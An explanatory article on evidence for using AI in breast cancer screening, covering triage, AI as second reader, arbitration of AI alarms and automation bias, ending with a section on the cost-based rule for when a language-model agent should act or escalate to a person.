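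Missing those cancers may still be worth the reading time saved, which the German data let us estimate roughly. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged examination. With two readers, that comes to about 170 hours of reading for each of the 20 cancers found in the AI group, or about 90 hours at the control group's detection rate. Untagged examinations took around two and a half hours per cancer. Reading the tagged examinations in the AI group also led to 94 recalls of healthy women for every cancer found. Germany is short of screening radiologists, and guidelines now recommend inviting women in their late forties and early seventies as well. Using the saved time to screen those women could easily find more cancers than leaving tagged examinations unread would miss. If the programme just kept the savings, women whose examinations went unread would lose some chance of having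 a cancer detected, and the only medical benefit to anyone would be fewer false alarms.

The Spanish tomosynthesis results do not support the same conclusion. Reading about 1,000 more examinations would have found one missed cancer, and overall detection did not improve enough to make up for such misses. A programme could reasonably leave low-scored ordinary mammograms unread but keep a human reader for tomosynthesis, at least until newer software does better on it.

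Adding up cancers also gives each one equal weight. The percentages reported for AITIC work out at about 16 more invasive cancers and 14 more in situ ones, and the invasive cancers found by the AI strategy were more often small, low-grade and confined to the breast. Finding these early may prevent serious disease later, but some in situ cancers would never have caused harm, and treating those harms women without helping them. A net gain of 30 could therefore be worth less than it seems if the 11 cleared cancers included fast-growing ones. Even a full list of their grades would not settle this, because there are so few cases.

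Women invited for screening also disagree about AI triage. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians to choose between hypothetical programmes that differed in the AI's role, its accuracy, who owned it and how soon results arrived. About 40% cared most about accuracy and had no clear objection to AI triage, 42% were strongly against AI, and the remaining 18% had concerns about it. On average, respondents would accept triage only if results came 21 days sooner, which is impossible because the usual wait is about two weeks. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* would accept AI if health professionals judged it at least as good as existing screening, but they wanted it to complement radiologists. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening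 in Serbia* reviews earlier surveys and reports that women in the UK supported triage less than having AI assist or replace one reader.

These preferences could change how many cancers screening finds, because some women may stay away. Pearce and colleagues estimated that introducing AI in ways that women dislike could cut participation by up to 22%. People do not always do what they say they will in a survey, and only a fifth of these respondents knew that two radiologists currently read each mammogram. But a fall of about 13% would cancel the whole increase in detection seen in Córdoba.

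## The Scottish GEMINI study: sending disagreements to review

In the German and Spanish studies, the AI's rating determined which examinations a programme could leave unread. A programme can instead have people read first and send an examination to another person when the AI disagrees with them. The AI's confidence then matters much less, because if a reader wants a recall and the AI rates the mammogram normal, another person has to settle the disagreement however high the AI's confidence is.

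GEMINI tested part of this idea in live screening in Aberdeen and simulated the rest. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 10,889 women screened between February and October 2023. The software, Mia, was made by Kheiron Medical Technologies of London. It scores each examination between 0 and 1 and recommends recall if the score is above a chosen threshold.

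### Eleven cancers from 1,345 disagreements

Two people read every mammogram, and if they disagreed, a third decided. None of them could see the output of Mia, the AI. This routine reading found 106 cancers. When it did not lead to a recall but Mia recommended one, the examination went to a panel of two or three senior readers, who saw up to three areas that Mia had outlined. They were instructed to recall women even for subtle changes that might indicate cancer.

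Mia's result differed from the readers' decision in this way on 1,345 examinations (12.4%). The panel recalled 55 of these women, and 11 (20%) had cancer, close to the 21.9% of recalled women in routine screening. These cancers raised detection from 9.7 to 10.7 per 1,000.

The panel reviewed about 122 examinations for each extra cancer it found, compared with about 6,700 for each cancer in Vara's 70% band in Norway. Disagreement was a far better guide to where another look would find cancer, but the two kinds of review correct different mistakes. The panel found cancers that people had missed and the AI had flagged, while reading the confident-normal band finds cancers that the AI has missed. GEMINI relied on routine double reading to find those.

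Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, six of them grade 2 and one grade 3. The other four were in situ, three of them high-grade. None of the invasive cancers was triple-negative. Lehnen and colleagues, who sent every examination with Transpara's top score to a consensus meeting, found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed. The nine invasive cancers among them were all of the type with the best outlook. GEMINI's extra cancers were more mixed, since three had the HER2 receptor, which that type lacks.

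Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, where a third reader decided against recall after one of the two routine readers had wanted it. For these four, the AI's alarm led to another review of a suspicion that a person had already raised. Both routine readers had cleared the other seven.

Kheiron had already tried the same trigger at four Hungarian sites. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports that 2,210 flagged examinations led to 70 recalls and the detection of 24 extra cancers, or one per 92 flags. The yield was much lower in South Birmingham, where 604 examinations that only Mia had flagged for recall led to six recalls and the detection of two cancers, according to an abstract by Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology*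 (2024).

### How the panel handled the alarms

A member of the Scottish team timed each review with a stopwatch.

| Time spent on review | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 (50.0%) | 0 |

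About 90% of the reviews took a minute or less, roughly as long as an ordinary reading. The panel dismissed 1,290 alarms. In 53.6% of these, the outlined area had not changed noticeably since earlier mammograms. In another 30.2% it looked benign, and in 7.0% it contained harmless calcium in a blood vessel. Most of the rest were surgical scars, areas that earlier tests had cleared, or outlines with no lesion in them.

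More than half of the false alarms therefore arose because the software did not use the women's previous images, which the readers had. De Vries and colleagues suggest that adding these images could reduce the work further, although earlier images made no significant difference in the Norwegian test.

The panel can reasonably dismiss an alarm quickly when an old image answers the question, but GEMINI cannot yet show how often the panel was wrong. Readers elsewhere have overruled correct alarms, including some for interval and next-round cancers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

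A stricter threshold would have cut alarms by a third, to 896, and still led to 45 recalls and found 10 of the 11 cancers. The other 449 reviews led to 10 more recalls and found one more cancer. Whether those extra reviews are worth doing depends mainly on how short of senior readers the programme is.

### Replacing the second reader only when the AI agrees

The extra reviews added 6% to the number of human readings, so a programme has to drop some routine readings to save work. If an AI simply replaces the second reader, every disagreement needs arbitration. Sossavi and colleagues warn that this may only shift work from reading to arbitration.

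*Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) proposed a way to avoid this. The first person reads the mammogram. If the AI reaches the same decision, it counts as the second reader and the case is closed. If it disagrees, a second person reads the mammogram and the usual procedure follows. In a simulation on 280,594 past examinations, this rule sent 2% of examinations to arbitration, compared with 13% when the AI was always the second reader. It also removed up to 87% of second human readings.

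De Vries and colleagues simulated this rule and a more cautious version, in which the AI replaces the second reader only if it and the first reader agree that nothing is wrong. They ran both at several thresholds and combined them with the extra reviews, making 17 workflows in all. Four of them show the main choices:

| Workflow | Human readings | Recalls | Routine cancers lost | Extra cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
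| Double reading plus extra review (live) | +6% | +11.3% | 0 | 11 |
| AI replaces second reader if both see nothing wrong | −37% | −12.2% | 0 | 0 |
| AI replaces second reader on any agreement, strictest threshold | −44% | −5.8% | 1 | 0 |
| Second row plus extra review (the main workflow) | −31% | −0.8% | 0 | 11 |

In the second row, the rule prevented about 59 recalls, none of which had led to a cancer diagnosis. The first reader and the AI would both have cleared these women, but the programme recalled them after a second reader became suspicious. In the main workflow, these prevented recalls roughly offset the 55 that the extra reviews added.

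The third row saves more work but missed a cancer. The miss came from the threshold, because at the strictest setting the AI classifies more examinations as normal and so agrees more often with a first reader who has overlooked something. Accepting agreement on a recall cannot cause a miss, because it only sends more women for tests.

The 31% saving in the main workflow assumes that one person reviews each alarm. With two reviewers the saving would be 25%, and with three it would be 19%. The panel that found the 11 cancers had two or three members. A programme would need to rely on a single reviewer to get the full saving, and GEMINI did not test whether one reviewer would find the same cancers.

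### How much weight the zero can bear

The rule lost none of the 106 cancers, which is encouraging, but the true loss rate could still be as high as about 3%. At the threshold used for the live alarms, which was one step stricter, the same rule would have lost at least one cancer.

The cautious rule did lose some cancers in a much larger simulation. Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, applied it to 306,839 past examinations from three English centres, using software from the same developer. Human readings fell by 39.6%, and detection fell by 0.11 cancers per 1,000 examinations, from 8.1 to 8.0. That is about one lost cancer per 9,000 examinations, or about 1.4% of the cancers found. At that rate, a study of GEMINI's size would lose about 1.2 cancers on average, and would lose none about 30% of the time.

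Leaving the examinations that AI classed as normal unread lost 5.6% of routinely found cancers in Spain but only 1% to 2% in Germany, so the German result gives less reason to keep a first reader. But Vara classed fewer than 60% of examinations as normal in Germany, while Mia classed about 85% as normal in GEMINI, and leaving such a large group unread is much riskier. In Norway, the lowest 80% of Vara's scores contained 3.3% of screen-detected cancers, and the lowest 90% contained 7.1%. A first reader lets a programme use a much broader definition of normal without losing that many cancers, but someone must then read every examination at least once.

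### When the first reader and the AI make the same mistake

Under the cautious rule, the programme loses a cancer only if three things happen: the first reader misses it, the AI misses it too, and the second reader would have caught it and persuaded the programme to recall the woman. The chance of the first two is

P(both miss) = P(reader misses) × P(AI misses, given that the reader missed).

Suppose the reader misses one cancer in seven and the AI misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss one in 70. If the AI misses only cancers that the reader also misses, they both miss one in ten, and the reader adds no protection.

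An independent reader limits the harm from AI errors, even when those errors are fairly common. In South Birmingham, Mia ran silently alongside routine reading and would not have recalled 20 of the 78 women whose cancers human readers found. Under the cautious rule, any of those cancers that the first reader had flagged would still have gone to a second person, even if the AI had given it the lowest possible score.

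Unlike MASAI's readers, the first reader in GEMINI did not see the AI's result, so that result could not lead the reader to dismiss a suspicion.

In practice, AI and radiologists miss some of the same cancers, but not all. The German third-reader study gives a rough idea of the overlap. Of the 105 cancers that double reading found, the AI missed 13. The average radiologist reading alone would have missed four or five of those 13, about a third, and about one in seven of the other 92. The cancers the AI missed were evidently harder for radiologists too, although 13 is a small sample.

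One of the 13 was a triple-negative cancer that had a very low score and that only one of the two radiologists noticed. Under the cautious rule, the outcome would have depended on which of them read the mammogram first.

A second human reader also shares mistakes with the first, perhaps more than an AI does. In a Swedish comparison described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists, AI make a great team in screening mammo*, the first reader and the best algorithm together found more cancers than the first and second readers did. That supports using AI for the second opinion, but not replacing the remaining person with another AI, since two models can also share errors.

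When the AI and the human readers make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to trigger a review. In the English simulation, the AI on its own flagged 41.2% of the interval cancers and agreed with the programme's decision not to recall for the other 59%. Some of those tumours were probably not visible, but a programme that reviews only disagreements can't tell which ones were visible.

The simulations also assume that people would read mammograms as they did before. The first readers in Aberdeen knew that a colleague would look at the same mammogram. In live use, they would know that a colleague might not look at it if the software agreed with them, which might make them more careful or more willing to leave doubtful cases to the software. The 2023 proposal raises a related concern about second readers, who would see only the cases on which the first reader and the AI disagree.

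### Examinations the AI could not read

Mia did not read 1,260 examinations (10.4%) because they fell outside its intended use. In Hungary, the same product could process about 98% of examinations. Women whose examinations the AI cannot read still need two human readers and gain nothing from the extra review. Including the unread examinations reduces the main workflow's saving from 31% to about 28%.

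An IT fault caused a larger gap when a session on the mammography system timed out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and 4,992 women's images never reached the AI. Their rates of cancer and recall were almost the same as other women's, so the fault probably did not bias the results. Everyone still had routine double reading. Under the cautious rule, the same fault could do harm if the system treated a missing AI result as agreement. The system has to send any examination without an AI result to a second person, as happened in MASAI.

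De Vries and colleagues tested one product in one region, and they have no interval-cancer results yet. Scottish women wait three years between screens, so follow-up takes longer than in most European programmes. Until it is complete, GEMINI cannot show how many cancers both the AI and the readers missed, or whether the 11 extra diagnoses prevented any interval cancers.

The thresholds were also out of date. Kheiron recommended recalibrating the software before the study, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the researchers kept thresholds from older data at the same centre. Mia then flagged 14.6% of women for recall, compared with 13.0% in the earlier data. A change in the mammography machines' software may have caused the increase. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a similar problem with Google's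 system at 12 NHS sites, where a shift in the data required new thresholds.

In Aberdeen the drift produced extra alarms, which took up some of the panel's time. Drift in the other direction would be harder to notice, because the AI would agree with more of the first reader's all-clears and fewer examinations would reach a second person.

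## Arbitration in two London centres: correct AI alarms that people overruled

Only years of follow-up will show how many of the AI alarms dismissed in Aberdeen were correct. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, by Lucy Warren and colleagues, avoided that wait by using old mammograms from two London centres, mostly taken in 2016. The researchers had the examinations arbitrated again, with an AI as one of the two readers. The women's records covered 39 months, which included the next NHS screen three years later, so the researchers knew which of the dismissed alarms had been correct.

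The study started with 25,000 women from each centre. Removing examinations that the AI could not process and a few with unclear records left 45,602 women. Screening had found cancer in 352 of them, another 136 had interval cancers, and 235 had next-round cancers.

Every examination went through two versions of double reading. The human arm used the recorded opinions of the two original readers. In the AI arm, Google's mammography system replaced the second reader. Whenever the centre's rules called for arbitration in either arm, a pair drawn from 22 radiologists and specialist radiographers made a new decision together. There were 8,732 arbitrations in all. Because both arms were arbitrated this way, any effect of working in a study rather than a clinic applied to both. Each pair looked first at the current mammogram and any earlier one. In the human arm, they then saw both original readers'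 notes. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but no scores.

### Most of the early warnings disappeared

The table counts an examination as flagged before arbitration if either of its two readers wanted a recall.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers flagged | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
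| Interval cancers flagged | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers flagged | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 124 of the 371 cancers that surfaced after the original screen, and the human arm flagged 51. After arbitration, the totals were 31 and 21, so the AI arm's lead in early detections fell from 73 to 10.

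Arbitration also spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall in the AI arm and about 2,300 in the human arm. The final results were nearly the same in both arms. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without. It was low in both arms because more than half of the cancers surfaced after the screen. The AI arm met the study's non-inferiority margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity.

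Arbitration was also less repeatable than one might expect. In the human arm, the pairs dismissed 26 screen-detected cancers that the original programme had recalled, although they had the same images and the same readers' opinions. Some of the old notes did not show where the suspicious area was, and the pairs knew that no woman's care depended on their decision. Still, if two panels can disagree about one screen-detected cancer in 14, ordinary variation between people will also cause some of the AI's correct alarms to be dismissed.

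The number of extra arbitrations depended on each centre's rules. The first centre arbitrated only when the two readers disagreed, and the AI raised its arbitrations by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. The second centre arbitrated every examination that either reader wanted to recall, so it already had 2,558 arbitrations, and the AI added 22%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so the AI may save time for some staff and add work for others.

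### What the pairs saw in the 93 overruled cases

In 93 cases, the AI had recommended recall for a woman who had cancer or later developed it, and the pair decided against recall. Thirteen of these were screen-detected cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The study's percentages make it possible to estimate how many alarms of each kind the AI had raised:

| What happened to the woman | AI alarms | Alarms overruled | Share overruled |
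|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | About 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer found later | About 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The pairs accepted nearly all of the alarms for cancers that the programme had found at the time, partly because the original first reader had usually flagged them too. They overruled alarms for future cancers about as often as they overruled false alarms, so they could barely tell women with future cancers from healthy women whom the AI had flagged by mistake.

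One reason is that the AI often correctly flagged a woman but marked the wrong place. Specialists outside the study had marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had boxed only the wrong places in 36 of these women, only the cancer in 24, and both the cancer and at least one harmless area in 20. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one and missed another.

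Some of these alarms were probably coincidences. The AI flagged about 7% of healthy women, and at that rate it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women later diagnosed with cancer even if their mammograms had shown no trace of disease. Counting an alarm as correct only if it marked the right place lowers the AI's own sensitivity from 27% to 16% for interval cancers and from 29% to 15% for next-round cancers. The 32.4% and 34.0% in the first table therefore overstate how much early detection arbitration could have lost.

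Wrong boxes may also have made the pairs distrust the correct ones. The 93 examinations averaged 1.27 wrong boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all examinations with cancer. The pairs said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. That difference is hard to interpret, because people who have just overruled an AI are likely to say they are dissatisfied with it.

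Earlier mammograms probably played a part too. The pairs had them for 75% of the overruled cancers but for only about half of all arbitrations in the AI arm. When earlier images existed, the pairs said these images had changed their decision in 66% or 71% of the overruled cases (the paper gives both figures), compared with 60% of arbitrations generally. An area that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, and the readers knew that the AI had not seen the older images. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said the AI was unreliable in cases with earlier images, and 12 said it flagged calcifications too often.

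### Was overruling them a mistake?

In Google's own account, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) write that the pairs "mistakenly overruled" the AI in these 93 cases. The pairs were wrong in these cases, but calling their decisions mistaken is harsh, because they correctly dismissed about 25 false alarms for every cancer they dismissed. If they had accepted all 2,400 alarms, 4% of the additional women recalled would have had cancer, compared with 20% of the women whom the AI arm did recall. Further tests might have missed many of those cancers anyway, because the AI had marked the wrong place or because there was not yet anything to find. If tests had found only the cancers that the AI had boxed correctly, they would have found cancer in about 2% of the additional women.

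Dismissing these alarms as a group was reasonable by the programme's usual standard for recall, but some individual dismissals were not. The 13 screen-detected cancers are the clearest errors, since other people had recalled the same women on the same images. The 24 women with a correct box and no distracting ones are the next most likely group, but Warren and colleagues do not report how many of those cancers a reader could have recognised at the time. That number would depend heavily on whether the reviewers knew the outcome, as the reviews of interval cancers showed.

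The dismissed alarms were still informative. Excluding the 13 screen-detected cancers, about 3.4% of the women whose alarms the pairs overruled had an interval or next-round cancer, compared with 0.8% of all women whose original screen had found nothing. A fourfold risk is too low to justify an immediate recall in most programmes, but it might justify an earlier appointment or an additional scan, both of which Warren and colleagues mention as possible uses of the AI. Either would give arbitration a third option when the readers see nothing convincing but the AI has been right more often than chance in the past.

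### A higher bar for alarms from an AI

The London pairs might have been just as sceptical of a human colleague who raised the same alarms. Arbitration kept 41% of the future cancers flagged in the human arm and 25% of those flagged in the AI arm, but the cancers that human readers flagged may have been easier to see.

A similar gap appeared in live screening in Sweden. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a consensus discussion followed if any of the three flagged an examination. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, compared the outcomes of the different kinds of flag. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, the discussions led to recall for 14.2% of examinations that a single radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those that only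 the AI had flagged. The figure was 57.2% when both radiologists had flagged the examination.

Yet the women recalled because of the AI were more likely to have cancer than those recalled because of a radiologist (Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*). This suggests that the radiologists demanded more evidence before accepting an AI's alarm, but it doesn't prove that they demanded too much. Radiologists who accept only the most convincing AI alarms will find cancer in a large share of those cases. Whether they should have recalled more women depends on how many of the women whose alarms they narrowly rejected had cancer, which these averages don't measure.

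An experiment in Strasbourg came closer to separating the source of an opinion from its quality. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes how four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was an AI in a random half of cases and one of five radiologists in the rest. The second reader saw the first reader's marks and then made the final decision. In another random half of cases, the researchers told the second reader whether the first reader was human.

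The final decision was right less often after an AI first reading (80.8% of breasts) than after a human one (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. But when the researchers compared correct AI readings with correct human ones, and wrong with wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had gone first. Most of that advantage came from second readers rejecting the AI's false alarms. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew who the first reader was (19.1%) than when they didn't (13.6%).

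This scepticism led second readers to dismiss 13 of the AI's correct marks on cancers, but none of the radiologists'. According to Sossavi and colleagues' figures, second readers were also better at rejecting false alarms (193 of 394, or 49%) than at finding cancers the first reader had missed (20 of 52, or 38%). The setting was artificial, with far more cancer than in real screening and no earlier mammograms. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

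### What a count before arbitration leaves out

Many estimates of what AI could add to screening don't cover what happens after an alarm goes to arbitration. One such estimate is in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the companion to the London study. Christopher Kelly and colleagues ran the same Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS services and calculated what would have happened if the AI had replaced one of the two readers. The first reader and the AI together missed 40 cancers that two human readers had flagged, and flagged 231 that the two human readers had missed. Of the 40 missed cancers, 35 were invasive or high-grade in situ. Detection before arbitration rose by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements.

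In the London study, most of the AI arm's gain was lost in arbitration. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 17% more cancers than the human arm (473 against 403). After arbitration, the difference was less than 3% (356 against 347), which could easily be due to chance.

Counting before arbitration also exaggerates the losses. At the two London centres, neither the first reader nor the AI had flagged three of the 352 screen-detected cancers. Only these three were recoverable misses caused by removing the second reader, about one for every 15,000 examinations. If the other three services were similar, a human reader had flagged most of the 40 lost cancers, but the programme had not recalled the women anyway.

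Researchers tried to include arbitration in a simulation based on 149,105 past examinations from the Australian state of Victoria. They compared five arrangements: the AI working alone, advising a single radiologist, replacing one of two readers, triaging examinations to one reader or two, and acting as a high-confidence filter. Under the filter, the AI recalls women with the highest scores and clears those with the lowest, and two radiologists read only the examinations in between.

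Replacing one reader with the AI found 33 more cancers than ordinary double reading and halved the number of human readings. The filter found 25 more cancers than double reading, led to 779 fewer unnecessary recalls and cut human readings by 81%. The AI alone found fewer cancers than double reading. So did triage when it sent 90% of examinations to a single reader who did not see the AI's result.

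The simulated arbitrator, however, was modelled on radiologists settling disagreements between two human readers. It upheld 97.5% of alarms when the woman had cancer, including interval cancers. The real pairs in London upheld only about a quarter of the AI's alarms for cancers that appeared later, so the Australian estimate for replacing a reader is probably too high. The estimate for the filter is less affected, because the filter's most confident alarms lead straight to a recall and nobody can overrule them. But the filter leaves scans that the AI confidently calls normal unread, with the losses already seen in Germany and Spain.

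A programme could adopt only half of the filter, sending the AI's most confident alarms directly to further tests while people continue to read the scans with low scores. Warren and colleagues suggest direct recall as an option, though a programme would first need to know how many healthy women it would recall. MASAI came close to direct recall by instructing radiologists to recall nearly all women whose scans were in the most suspicious 1%, but the radiologists still cleared most of them.

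The simulation also tested what would happen if people switched to the AI's decision when they disagreed with it. Replacing one reader with the AI remained better than ordinary double reading until the arbitrator switched in about 30% of disagreements. Triage depended more on how people responded. It matched double reading if readers corrected 15% of the decisions that they had got wrong and the AI had got right, but its sensitivity fell by several percentage points if they instead adopted the AI's errors.

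### Thresholds set on old data

The number of alarms that reach arbitration depends on the AI's threshold, which can go out of date. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system silently on 9,266 examinations at 12 London sites for about two months in the winter of 2023–24, using thresholds they had set on mammograms from around 2016. At the two services that run those sites, the AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

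After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds. The AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, against 4.7% for the human readers at both services. The target was an AI recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, and at one service the rate was still well outside that range.

The AI ranked examinations as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data, but a given score no longer meant the same thing. Newer mammography machines were one likely cause. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective, and the mix of women differed. The same kind of shift could change how many examinations fall into a confident-normal band.

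Recall rates are a convenient warning sign because they are available within days, but missed cancers are much harder to monitor. The two months of live data contained only 73 cancers, so a fall of five percentage points in sensitivity would have meant three or four more misses, too few to distinguish from chance. Interval cancers would take up to three years to appear. Warren and colleagues found a possible loss of sensitivity on Siemens machines, which supplied less than 1% of the AI's training images but made up about 16% of the machines in NHS screening. Sensitivity on Siemens images was 5.7 percentage points lower in the AI arm than in the human arm, but the difference is very uncertain because it is based on only 35 cancers.

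### When people accept a wrong all-clear

Arbitration can also fail in the opposite way, when people go along with an AI that is wrong, and this may have happened in London. The first reader flagged 17 screen-detected cancers that the AI had not marked. All 17 went to arbitration, where the pairs could see that the AI had found nothing. They dismissed 11, so most of these AI errors went uncorrected even though a person had caught them. By comparison, the pairs dismissed only 13 of the about 332 screen-detected cancers that the AI had marked. The 17 were probably fainter than the rest, and pairs who had not seen an AI result might have dismissed many of them too. The human arm lost about as many screen-detected cancers overall, so the AI did no net harm.

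Experiments give stronger evidence. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced NHS readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then assessed the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI. An eye-tracker recorded where they looked. The test set contained 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader found 71% of these without the AI and 39% with it.

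The readers' eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases, 0.44 instead of 0.47. The researchers interpret this as a sign that readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area (Hall, 2026, in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

The readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21% without AI. So they became less inclined to recall women both when the AI missed a cancer and when it raised a false alarm. Part of the change may be unrelated to AI, because the AI-assisted reading always came second and the readers may have recalled fewer women the second time.

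Low AI scores may also have reassured the arbitrators. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly flagged when they read it without AI. Only two flagged it when the screen showed the AI's marks, labelled with suspicion scores of 10% and 35%.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists categorised 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

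These experiments included far more AI errors than a screening programme would see, so they cannot show how often AI errors would mislead radiologists in practice. The higher error rate does not necessarily exaggerate the bias, because a reader who notices an AI failing on a quarter of cases has more reason to distrust it than one who has seen thousands of correct low scores.

### Showing the AI's opinion before or after

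Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested in Milan whether it helps to withhold the AI's opinion until the radiologist has formed one. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they altered 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category and showed them to six radiologists. The timing made almost no difference. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct opinion in 33.9% when they saw it after their own reading.

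Both rates roughly halved, to 17.8% and 17.2%, when the radiologists saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. This result is uncertain because they always read with heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so they may have learned to be more careful by then, and because there were only six of them.

What the AI is allowed to change may matter more than when people see its results. The German safety net could lead a radiologist to add a suspicion but never to drop one. The extra reviews by de Vries and colleagues worked the same way. At the London centres, an AI result that showed nothing could count against a first reader's correct suspicion.

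Some designs use the AI mainly to screen out unnecessary recalls. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested this by having an AI score the abnormalities that human readers had decided to investigate. At one cutoff, it would have prevented 30.1% of false recalls, but sensitivity would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%. Of 305 malignant lesions, the AI would have dismissed about 17 that people had correctly sent for tests. A programme that wants fewer false alarms might accept that loss, but the AI would then be overruling people in the very cases where they had corrected its mistake.

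Warren and colleagues propose several changes to help people judge AI alarms, including a confidence value for each box, a label for the type of lesion, fewer unnecessary marks and an AI that uses earlier mammograms. They also suggest telling readers how past cases turned out. Ordinary screening provides little of that feedback, because a panel that dismisses a correct alarm may not hear about the cancer for up to three years, if at all. Hall quotes Paola Clauser's editorial on the eye-tracking study. Clauser, of the Medical University of Vienna, recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. She warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a reliable system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

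## Language models choosing between acting and asking: the cost of a wrong action

An AI agent has to choose between acting and asking at every step, whereas a screening programme can apply one threshold to every mammogram. The agent's possible actions also range from fixing a typo to deleting a customer's records. *Act or Escalate?*, an experiment published in April 2026 by Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo and Harang Ju, tests a simple version of this choice. A language model reads a case and predicts what a person decided, for example whether a lender approved a loan. It then receives its own prediction and either acts on it or hands the decision to a person. Handing over takes some of the person's time. The experiment treats acting on a wrong prediction as worse than that lost time, and acting on a right one as no loss.

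### When a question is worth asking

Let a question cost one unit and a wrong action cost *R* units. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *R* on average, while asking always costs 1. Asking is therefore cheaper whenever

(1 − *p*) × *R* > 1, which is the same as *p* < 1 − 1/*R*.

If a wrong action is ten times as bad as asking a question, the model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 90%. At 85%, acting would on average be 1.5 times as bad as asking, and at 95% it would be half as bad. If a wrong action is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99.9%. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applies the same calculation to routing support requests, with a ratio of five and a threshold of 80%.

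In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the same rule for pattern-recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. The system rejects a case if the most likely class has a probability below 1 − *t*, which is the rule above with *t* = 1/*R*. If the system knows the probabilities exactly, no other rule rejects fewer cases at the same error rate.

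The calculation also assumes that the person who answers is always right. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) drop that assumption in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. Suppose the reviewer is right with probability *a*, and a reviewer's mistake costs as much as the model's. Asking then costs 1 + (1 − *a*) × *R*, and the threshold falls to *a* − 1/*R*. With *R* at 1,000 and a reviewer who is right 99% of the time, the model should ask when its confidence is below 98.9%, instead of 99.9%. If the model is more likely to be right than the reviewer, it should never ask, however large *R* is. But real reviewers are more reliable on some cases than on others, as the London arbitrations showed.

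### What a screening cut-off implies about costs

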